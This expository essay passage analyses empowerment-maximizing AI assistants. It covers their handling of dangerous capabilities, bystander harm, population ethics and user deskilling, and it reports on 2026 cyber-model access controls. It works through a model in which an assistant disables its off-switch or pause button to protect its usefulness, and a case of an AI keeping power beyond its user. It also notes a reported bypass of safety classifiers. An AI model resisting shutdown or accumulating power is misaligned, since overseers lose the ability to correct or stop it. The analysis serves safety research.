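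Heitzig and Potham's assistant may also still hand over the capability past the limit, where refusing scores better. Under soft maximization, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to (expected sum)^(−β_r), where β_r sets how strongly it maximizes. With β_r = 10 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the killings, it would hand over the capability 48% of the time, and a user it refused could ask again.

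The problem grows with the population, because this formula depends on the ratio of the two sums. In a model that covers eight billion people with 10 bits each, 1,000 certain deaths raise the sum by about 0.01%. An assistant with β_r = 10 would then be almost as likely to agree as to refuse, and β_r would have to be about 36,000 for it to refuse 99% of the time. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization partly to limit the damage when the measure of power is wrong, but here the measure correctly ranks refusing above agreeing, and soft maximization makes the assistant less likely to refuse.

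### Would the rule forbid cars?

Cars also give their users more options and sometimes kill other people. Suppose a car gives a driver who has 10 bits of empowerment another 3 bits for a year, but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived another 40 years with 10 bits. Whether the assistant provides the car depends on how much weight it gives to those 40 years.

| How the assistant counts the victim's lost years | Highest risk it accepts | Does it provide the car? |
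|---|---|---|
| This year only | 1 in 1,170 | Yes |
| 40 years, yearly discount factor 0.9 | 1 in 11,500 | Yes |
| 40 years, no discounting | 1 in 47,000 | No |

So the rule can forbid an ordinary car, but the example leaves out the car's benefits to other people. If the driver also makes deliveries that give 20 neighbours an extra tenth of a bit each, the total benefit is about 0.0022, slightly more than the expected harm of 0.0020, so the assistant provides the car even without discounting.

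The assistant could also look for a safer tool. A car with a speed limiter might give the driver 2.8 extra bits instead of 3, at a tenth of the risk. It keeps 98% of the benefit by this measure, and the assistant would provide it in every row of the table. The rule is less restrictive than it first appears if the assistant can offer a limited version of what the user asked for.

### Predicting what the user will do

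Heitzig and Potham discuss dangerous capabilities only informally. For self-harm, their standard is that the person will most probably not come to harm. They think the assistant would be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality in power. "Most probably" is a much looser standard than one in a million, and applying either standard requires an estimate of what the user will do.

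Their assistant is goal-agnostic, so when it calculates how well one person could reach a goal, it averages over all the goals that other people might have. Suppose it predicts the user's behaviour in the same way, treating all goals as equally likely, and one of those goals is to kill everyone in the town. With 1,000 goals on the list, the predicted chance that the user will try to do this is up to 1 in 1,000, so refusing scores better for everyone. If the designer divides the harmless goals more finely until there are ten million, the chance falls to 1 in ten million and agreeing scores better for everyone, even though the users haven't changed.

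The designer can't simply remove the murderous goal, because Heitzig and Potham require every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal. But a broad goal that most people would pursue harmlessly could include the state in which the townspeople are dead, and the model might then predict almost no killings.

A better model would use facts about the user's situation. A pharmacist who asks about lethal doses is probably trying to avoid them, and an assistant could learn this from how pharmacists behave. Learning from past behavior works for common harms like car crashes, but not for a one-in-a-million risk of mass murder. Even three million harmless uses in a row would barely justify 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million. A would-be murderer also has a strong reason to pose as a pharmacist.

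A user's words are often the best evidence of what they intend to do. If someone asks how to get into a house and adds that they want to hurt the person inside, an assistant should refuse. A goal-agnostic assistant could learn that people who say such things often act on them, but it would then effectively be estimating the user's goal.

### Turning the objective against someone

A user might also want to make somebody else powerless. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that changing the sign of its objective is trivial and would make the "assistive" agent minimize a person's empowerment. Myers and colleagues imagine someone using such an agent to handicap political opponents.

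In the four-door example, a reversed assistant would lock three doors or make all four lead to the same room. Either would reduce the person's score from 2 bits to 0. The assistant wouldn't need to know which room the person wanted, so an opponent couldn't protect a plan by keeping it secret. But it would need access to the target's actions, which is harder to get from an opponent than from a willing user.

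Counting everyone's power offers no protection if the person who controls the assistant can make it minimize people's power instead, or change the list of people who count. Heitzig and Potham suggest making an assistant plan for a small chance that it will turn into one that minimizes power. This would give it a reason to leave people less dependent on it, which could limit the damage from a later reversal, but only for people the original assistant was trying to help.

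### Who could use the strongest hacking models in 2026

AI developers faced a similar choice in 2026, although they cited misuse rather than empowerment scores. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, along with more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

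Independent assessments supported much of the concern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

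Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of new flaws rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on looking for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

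This strengthens the case for restriction, since the clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need most. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that wide availability would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. The classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. An older model answered the flagged requests instead, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

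The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The reasoning resembles that in the 1,001-person example, where a very small chance of a very large harm outweighs a modest benefit to one user. The margin makes the model less useful to the many people with legitimate requests.

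Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Withholding a capability prevents little harm if people can easily get it elsewhere.

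The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. US government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### The case for giving defenders more access

While the controls were in force, 42 security leaders and researchers signed an open letter against them. They called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western cyber defenders, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Many signatories worked for companies that would use the models, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their argument reveals a gap in the 1,001-person example, which assumes that nobody else can kill the town.

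Suppose instead that an outsider has a two in a million chance of killing everyone, and that the user would halve this risk if the assistant gave them the capability. The assistant should then agree unless the user's own chance of killing everyone is above about 1.9 in a million, compared with about 0.9 before. If the outsider's chance were 200 in a million, the limit would rise to about 101 in a million. The case for wide access is therefore strongest when attackers are likely to get the capability anyway and defenders can quickly put it to good use.

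Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that turning a powerful model into reliable defence takes experiments by many kinds of people, including students and open-source volunteers. Limiting access to a short list of large organizations leaves most of these people out and gives the developer a lot of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI also vets who can use its more capable security models.

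In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not give it other instructions. Like the car with a speed limiter, this provides much of the benefit at a lower risk. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. It relaxes the safeguards for them based on who they are and what work they do. A goal-agnostic assistant is supposed to do without this kind of evidence about a user's purpose.

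## Bystanders who lose when an assistant serves someone else

An assistant can also harm people its user doesn't want to harm. Suppose a robot in a care home clears a path for one resident by pushing a trolley against another resident's door. The first resident can now reach more places, but the second can't get out. If the robot's score covers only the first resident, trapping the second doesn't lower it.

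Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this problem in small simulated worlds in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they revised in 2026 as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Assistive robots usually work among several people. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies such robots, as saying that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life a lot easier.

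### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total discounted effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. Any reduction counts, however small, so a rate of disempowerment measures how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost.

This definition of disempowerment compares the assistant with one that acts at random, which has an odd effect. A robot that shoves boxes around at random will sometimes free a trapped person by accident. A robot that always walks past that person therefore counts as disempowering them, even though they would be just as stuck without it.

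Some losses to bystanders are acceptable. An assistant that books the last table at a restaurant takes that option away from other diners, and a rule against ever reducing anyone else's options would stop it from booking anything scarce. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the loyalty of agents that deal with other people for a user. Such an agent should protect the user's private information and hold the user's position under pressure.

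Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a bystander loses from repeated local trade-offs. A local trade-off is an action that raises the user's score and lowers the bystander's by at least some fixed amount, such as closing a gap that the bystander needs. If a trained assistant makes more of these trade-offs than a random one would, the bystander loses at least the number of extra trade-offs times that fixed amount, minus whatever the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour.

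For example, if the assistant makes five extra trade-offs (a discounted count) and the bystander loses 0.4 bits in each, the total loss is 2 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour helps the bystander by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such trade-offs. Yang and colleagues measured this in experiments.

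### Four hundred small worlds

The revised paper uses 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability:

- The assistant can push boxes next to it.
- It can push and pull them.
- It has no body and can move any box.
- It can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

Each layout is a five-by-five grid with a user and a bystander, neither of whom can move boxes. At the start, boxes trap the user, while the bystander can reach their goal. The two don't compete, because each earns a reward for reaching their own goal, whatever the other does.

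The empowerment-maximizing assistant scores a situation by modeling the user taking each possible action once, after which everyone moves at random until three steps have passed. It calculates how much the first action reveals about where the user ends up. This is a lower bound on channel capacity, though Yang and colleagues call it a lower bound on effective empowerment. The simulated users actually head straight for their goals, so their effective empowerment could be close to 0.

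The comparison assistant tried to get the user to their goal. It knew the goal, so it represents perfect goal inference. Depending on the level of ability, the empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, and the comparison assistant did so in 49% to 96%.

Assistants hindered bystanders in several ways. An assistant with a body sometimes stood on the bystander's goal and kept the bystander out, because nobody can walk through such an assistant. Assistants also moved boxes into places where they created a bottleneck or trapped a bystander. The most capable assistant could freeze the bystander.

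At that highest level of ability, bystanders did better under empowerment than under goal inference, plausibly because an empowerment assistant has less to gain from freezing them. Freezing a bystander who might get in the user's way helps an assistant that cares only about one route to one goal. But a frozen bystander is also an obstacle that stays put, which is a drawback for an assistant that counts all the places the user could go. The protection this gave bystanders was only a side effect of the assistant being goal-agnostic.

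In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand and included narrow passages, which they say the effect requires. They trained assistants on four objectives: their own estimate of effective empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance estimate, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' two measures of choice. With each objective, the assistant harmed the bystander in all four example layouts. When the team moved the goals and keys in one layout, the empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. The random layouts give a better idea of how common the problem is, although they still start with a trapped user, who has a lot to gain from moving boxes.

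A less capable assistant wasn't necessarily safer. In the hand-designed layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much. It also couldn't pull a box back out of a passage.

These bystanders were programs that followed the shortest path to a goal. A real person could shout at the robot or ask the user to call it off, so the rates don't apply to actual care homes. The experiments show that an assistant can learn to hold someone in place even when it has no hostile instructions and no one is competing with its user.

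### Adding the bystander's score

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 variations where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. Bystanders also earned more reward than under the original objective, but users earned less. In one layout that the paper shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

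*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), a short conference abstract by the same team, had described extensions of empowerment that would help one person without harming another. The full results support the claim about avoiding harm better than the claim about helping, because protecting the bystander disadvantaged the user.

Some of that loss may be avoidable. In one hand-designed layout, the robot pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in, when it could have stepped aside instead. Both actions helped the user equally, so the user's score gave the robot no reason to prefer the harmless one. The table shows a similar choice for the care-home robot, with made-up scores in bits.

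| What the robot does | User | Neighbour | Plain sum | Neighbour's score weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the trolley against the neighbour's door | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| Puts the trolley away | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.15 |
| Spends the morning helping the neighbour | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.26 |

If the robot counts only the user's empowerment, the first two choices tie. If it weights the neighbour's empowerment equally, it abandons its user for the morning. Any weight on the neighbour above 0 and below about 0.9 makes it put the trolley away. But a low weight allows harm in other cases. At 0.1, the robot would take 10 bits of empowerment from the neighbour to give the user slightly more than 1 bit.

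### Giving the most weight to people with the least power

Heitzig and Potham combine the goal-attainment power of everyone on the designer's list:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how much more weight the formula gives to people with less power. With ξ = 1, the formula takes the sum of penalties from the 1,001-person town and turns it into a score that rises as the penalties fall.

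If two people have 3 bits and 1 bit, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and P is 0.68. If each has 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and P is 1. The total is 4 bits in both cases, so an assistant that maximizes the plain sum of bits would not favour the equal split. If we treat the care-home scores as powers, the formula makes the robot put the trolley away (0.73) rather than spend the morning with the neighbour (0.59).

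An assistant that shares out money under this formula will usually split it equally between people in similar positions. But if, for example, two people each needed a wheelchair ramp and there was only enough money for one, it would buy a ramp for one of them, because half a ramp would help neither.

The formula also makes some losses impossible to offset. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, meaning a choice between two things. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the first person loses that choice, their term alone becomes 1, so the sum stays above its original value of 1 however much power the second person gains. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. They relate this to minimal individual rights, the idea that some choices should remain a person's own whatever other people would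 gain.

With ξ = 1, however, the guarantee holds against the gains of only one other person. If two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2, the formula gives a better score even when the first person loses their last choice. The protection is weaker still in a large town. The loss adds 0.5 to the sum, and each neighbour who goes from 10 bits to 11 subtracts 1/2,048, so 1,025 such neighbours outweigh it.

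A higher ξ gives stronger protection. With ξ = 2, it would take more than a million of those neighbours, and with ξ = 4 about a trillion, which exceeds the world's population. But a higher ξ also makes the assistant less loyal to its user. If the user has 6 bits and a neighbour has 1, an extra bit for the neighbour counts 32 times as much as one for the user when ξ is 1, and about a million times when ξ is 4. An assistant that could help either of them would then almost never choose its user. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

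### When the number of people changes

So far, the list of people has been fixed. If it can change, each additional person lowers P, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. Heitzig and Potham require that adding an all-powerful person make no difference, so adding anyone with less than unlimited power makes the score worse.

When ξ = 1, P for n people with I bits each is I − log₂ n. A town of 1,024 people with 10 bits each scores 10 − 10 = 0, while a person with 1 bit, alone in the world, scores 1. By this measure, a world with one nearly powerless inhabitant is better than the flourishing town.

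Problems with population ethics (the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist) can arise within a single family, although Heitzig and Potham expect them in "very large contexts". Two adults with 10 bits each have a P of 9. If they have a baby with 1 bit, P falls to about 1. Once the child has grown up and also has 10 bits, P rises only to 8.4. The assistant in the earlier example, which already had a reason to keep the couple free to travel, would therefore have a second reason to keep them childless.

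If the score is a plain sum of everyone's power, every additional person with any power raises it. A trillion people with 0.2 bits each then score 200 billion bits, while ten billion people with 10 bits each score only 100 billion. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. An average avoids this result, but it falls when someone with below-average power is born and rises when such a person disappears.

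The designer can change these incentives by deciding who stays on the list and when. The table leaves out effects on other people and assumes that everyone alive has some power.

| Who is on the list | Effect of a birth on the score | Effect of a death on the score |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, plain sum | Raises it | Lowers it |
| People alive now, P | Lowers it | Raises it |
| The same, but the dead stay on at 0 bits, P | Lowers it | Lowers it |
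| Everyone who might ever live, at 0 bits before birth and after death, P | Raises it | Lowers it |

The second row rewards deaths, as did the earlier model that stopped when the patient died. Keeping the dead on the list fixes this but still penalizes births. The last row rewards births, which gives the assistant a reason to bring as many of the listed people into existence as it can. Somebody also has to decide how many possible people to list.

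Another approach is to count only people who will exist whatever the assistant does. Parfit observed that small changes in the timing of conception lead to different children. An assistant that rearranges a town's working hours would therefore affect which children are born there, and before long every new child's existence would depend on its actions. The assistant would then count only people who are already alive or soon to be born, and it could use up what later generations need without lowering its score.

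Heitzig and Potham's main formula counts future people, because it calculates P at every moment for whoever is alive then. But a future town with half as many people, equally powerful, scores 1 bit higher at every moment. They also describe a version that first scores each person's whole life and then combines those scores. This version counts the power a child will have as an adult, but a birth still adds a positive term, which lowers the overall score.

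### Who draws up the list

Even with a fixed population, whether someone is on the list can reverse what the assistant does. If a toddler isn't on it, the assistant treats them as just another object that can get in the parents' way. If the toddler is on it with 2 bits of empowerment, each extra bit for them counts 64 times as much as one for a parent with 8. An assistant that runs the household would then spend nearly all its effort on the child. That might suit some families, but the formula gives this result only because small children can do so little.

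If two neighbours can repair a bridge only by working together, they have a power that neither has alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could also score the collective power of every group. But twenty people can form more than a million groups, so in practice a designer would have to choose which ones to include, such as households, companies or unions. Someone who belonged to five of the chosen groups would then affect five more terms in the sum than someone who belonged to none.

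The people who might decide whom an assistant should empower have interests of their own. A hospital that buys a robot to help its nurses could list only the staff as people to empower, and then the patients would be bystanders. Declining to choose a formula for combining people's interests doesn't avoid the problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent serving several users with conflicting interests has to combine those interests in some way, because its actions will benefit some users and harm others.

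Most current assistants aren't built to account for people other than their user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one user that end up involving other people. It calls someone a "non-user" if they don't operate the assistant but are still affected by it, for example because its sensors pick them up or its user has told it about them. Standard chat formats have a single role for everything a human types or says, so an assistant in a shared room can mistake a visitor's words for its user's.

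Including bystanders among the people whose empowerment an assistant maximizes would protect them from some harms but expose them to others. Yang and colleagues note that maximizing joint empowerment requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them. To calculate a visitor's goal-attainment power, a household robot would have to find out whether they can climb the stairs, how often they make mistakes and what they might want to do. Some visitors would rather be left out of the calculation than have the robot collect this information.

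## An assistant that counts its own work as the user's power

An assistant can raise its user's empowerment score by taking over the user's work. Suppose a robot carpenter can make any of 1,024 pieces of furniture, and its owner chooses which one. Each order leads to a different result, so the owner has 10 bits of empowerment, even if they have never used a saw. Without the robot, they could make eight simple pieces, which would give them 3 bits.

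The owner's own skill adds nothing to the 10 bits, because the robot can make those eight pieces too. If the owner gives up their workbench to make room for a machine that lets the robot make another 1,024 pieces, the score rises to 11 bits. The owner then gets out of practice, and what they could do alone falls from 3 bits to 0, but the score stays at 11 while the robot is working. An assistant that maximizes the score therefore has a reason to make its user more dependent whenever that lets the assistant do more.

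Effective empowerment gives the same result if the owner orders all the pieces equally often, and so does goal-attainment power if the robot is reliable. All three measures depend only on how orders relate to results, so the score is the same whether the owner could check every joint or has no idea why the chairs stay up. The ability to stop the robot also adds little to the score. If "stop" is one more order on a list of 1,024, it adds 0.0014 bits, as much as another stool would.

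### Which off-switch the assistant leaves on

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI would let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham work through a case with one user and an assistant that has two buttons. The pause button stops the assistant until the user restarts it, and the destroy button stops it for good. The assistant can disable either button before the user presses it.

The user can reach y goals while the assistant is running and a smaller number, x, while it isn't. The paper describes x and y as bits but uses them as numbers of goals in its equations. Each working button adds one goal. At every step there is a fixed chance p that the user has the assistant paused and a fixed chance q that they destroy it. The assistant picks the setting with the best long-term score. With the inequality parameters set to 1, the best score comes from keeping down the penalty 2^(−bits),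 which is 1 divided by the number of goals the user can reach.

For most values of these numbers, the assistant leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help to the user permanently and a pause would only interrupt it.

A working pause button lowers the penalty from 1/y to 1/(y + 1) while the assistant is running, and raises it to 1/(x + 1) while it is paused. If the destroy button is off, it follows from Heitzig and Potham's equations that the assistant leaves the pause button on only when

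p < (x + 1) / (γ × y × (y − x))

where γ is the assistant's discount factor per step. The table uses γ = 0.99 and a user who can reach 100 goals with the assistant's help.

| Goals the user can reach without the assistant | How often the user can have it paused before it disables the button |
|---|---|
| 99 | Any amount |
| 90 | 9.2% of the time |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.02% |

So the more a user depends on the assistant, the less pausing it allows. If the user gradually loses the ability to do things alone, a pause button that worked at first may later stop working.

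The assistant is less willing to leave the destroy button on than the pause button. If the user can reach 90 goals alone and 100 with the assistant's help, and there is a 1% chance of a pause, the assistant leaves the destroy button on only if the chance that the user presses it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step. When the user is unlikely enough to destroy it, the assistant leaves both buttons on. It disables both if the user would pause it nearly all the time, unless its help is worth less than one extra goal.

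The proof assumes that the assistant always takes the best option, but Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximization, and the options here have very similar scores. Suppose p and q are both 1%, and the assistant chooses one setting and keeps it. With β_r = 5, the value in their 2025 experiment, there is a 37% chance that it leaves only the pause button enabled, a 35% chance that it disables both buttons and a 28% chance that it leaves both enabled.

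Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. As with useful lies, they consider it unclear whether this is undesirable, because the refusal would raise people's total power by the system's own measure. But that measure counts the assistant's work as the user's power, so it can be no more accurate than the assistant's estimate of its own usefulness.

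The example also treats pauses as random, but real users are most likely to pause an assistant when it is doing something wrong. Suppose an assistant believes its user can reach 100 goals with it and 50 without it, but it is actually getting in the way, and the user can reach 50 with it and 60 without it. If the user tries to pause it more than 1% of the time, it will disable the button, even though pausing it would help.

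### When the AI gains more power than the user

Heitzig and Potham also warn that an assistant might gain more power for itself than for the person it serves. For example, an AI that does research and reports its findings might make some discoveries that only it can understand and use.

In the 2025 version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls a separate part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and the AI can read the rest. The AI hands over the switches that the person can use and keeps the others, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't help the person. Then it opens the next box. If each box holds ten switches and the person can read four of the labels, after 20 boxes the person has 80 switches and the AI has 120.

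At first the AI has no reason to use its switches, since it doesn't know how the person would want them set. But if the next box opens only after the AI has flipped the switches it kept, it will flip them. For each new box, it changes six parts of the world without knowing whether the person minds, to give them control over another four. If some switches could destroy the world, the AI would stop opening boxes once the danger outweighed the gain, but under soft maximization it might still open another by mistake.

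Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether an AI that seeks power is a problem if people gain power too. The person with 80 switches can do more than before, but whether they keep that control now depends on what the AI does with its 120 switches. The objective has no term that distinguishes having more control from being able to keep it.

### Planning for the assistant to fail

As a remedy for dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it might stop working.

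Suppose the robot carpenter's owner can't make anything yet. If the robot does all the work, the owner has 10 bits while it runs and 0 bits after it breaks down. If the robot spends much of its time teaching, it has time to offer only 128 pieces, or 7 bits, but after a breakdown the owner can make eight pieces alone, or 3 bits.

Whether the robot teaches depends on how it averages over the two outcomes. If f is the chance that the robot has broken down, the average number of bits is 10(1 − f) when it does everything and 7(1 − f) + 3f when it teaches, so teaching scores better only if f is above 50%. Heitzig and Potham's objective instead averages 2^(−bits), where lower is better. This gives (1 − f)/1,024 + f when the robot does everything and (1 − f)/128 + f/8 when it teaches, so teaching scores better if f is above 1/129, or about 0.8%.

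| Chance of a breakdown | Average bits: does everything | Average bits: teaches | Average penalty: does everything | Average penalty: teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 7.00 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 9.90 | 6.96 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 6.60 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 4.60 | 0.600 | 0.078 |

An assistant that averages bits would teach only if it expected to fail more than half the time. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, a modest risk of failure is enough to make it teach, because the penalty for being left with nothing is so large.

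The assistant could still be overconfident. A robot that puts its chance of a breakdown at 0.1% won't teach its owner, so the designer may have to make it assume a higher risk than the real one. Heitzig and Potham suggest an assumed failure rate above 1 − γ, or 1% per step if γ is 0.99. The tradeoff is that the owner has 7 bits of power instead of 10 for as long as the robot works.

The robot also needs to know what its owner can do alone. If it wrongly believes that an untaught owner could already make eight pieces, it will calculate no benefit from teaching, whatever the failure rate.

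Teaching also makes the robot more willing to let its owner pause it. By the formula above, a robot that does everything would disable the pause button if its owner used it more than about once in 520,000 steps. A robot that has taught its owner would accept about one pause in 1,700 steps, which is 300 times as many but still very few. Planning for a breakdown prepares the owner for the robot stopping, but it does much less to help an owner who wants to stop a working robot.

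### Skills people lose when an AI helps

There is some evidence that help from an AI can leave people less able to work alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar while working on a series of problems, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried the same three final problems. The table shows the results on those three problems.

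| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI help | Solved: no AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

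How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without an AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

The experiments don't show that people lost a skill permanently. The AI help lasted only about ten minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem, so some may simply have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues cite two trials from 2025 that covered longer periods of study. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly avoided this. André Barcaui found lasting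 losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI help.

Other people never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

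The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to check code that an AI has written. A person who delegates the work may therefore also become less able to supervise it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant. People who used it in three of these ways, which included asking only conceptual questions and asking for explanations of the code, had average scores of 65% to 86%, while the other three groups averaged 24% to 39%. Each group contained only a few people, so the exact numbers mean little. Empower, the coding assistant that stops where the user is likely to have a decision to make, might keep users more involved, but Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether users learned more.

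Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when asking was easier. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with the AI overstated how well they would do alone. An assistant that judged its user's ability from their joint work could also overestimate that ability, and so fail to teach the user.

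### Choices that narrow while the options stay open

An assistant can also change what people try to do. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this will happen even if an AI is aligned with people's intentions, meaning that it does what they would approve of.

An AI that advises people can influence their intentions. If it tries to satisfy those intentions, it can look for better solutions to people's problems, or it can make their wishes simpler and more predictable. The second may be easier. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't, and evolution hasn't given us a reliable way to tell the difference. In the study of Claude conversations, some users who let the chatbot decide for them seem to have been content with the result.

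Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. The options are equally rewarding in the long run, but random outside influences change how much the person values each one. Over 10,000 choices, the person keeps using all four. When the researchers add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks the person values most and slightly raises how much the person values it, the person ends up choosing only one option, even though the AI's influence is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences.

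A push this small can matter because it is always in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps, pushes of 0.005 add up to 50, while random pushes of plus or minus 1 mostly cancel out and typically leave a total change of about 100. The AI's recommendations then reinforce whatever preference has emerged. But the simulated person never gets bored with the favourite, so we can't tell from the simulation how strong the effect would be in real life.

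The person can still choose any of the four options, so channel capacity and goal-attainment power would both stay at 2 bits. Effective empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 0, reflecting the loss, but it would fall just as far for someone who had tried everything and found out what they liked.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI should evaluate its effects on people's agency separately from whether they approve of its actions. They want AI systems to increasingly do this evaluation themselves, because people can't foresee the effects of very complex actions. People would then depend on an AI to find out how much control they still have.

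### Tools, other people and gradual disempowerment

People have always gained power through tools and other people, so it may seem unfair to penalize an AI because its user depends on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of buying coffee. The customer relies on farmers, transport workers and baristas, and probably couldn't do any of their jobs. Having to grow their own beans would hardly make the customer more powerful. Under a score that excluded everything people do with help, a wheelchair would also add nothing to its user's power.

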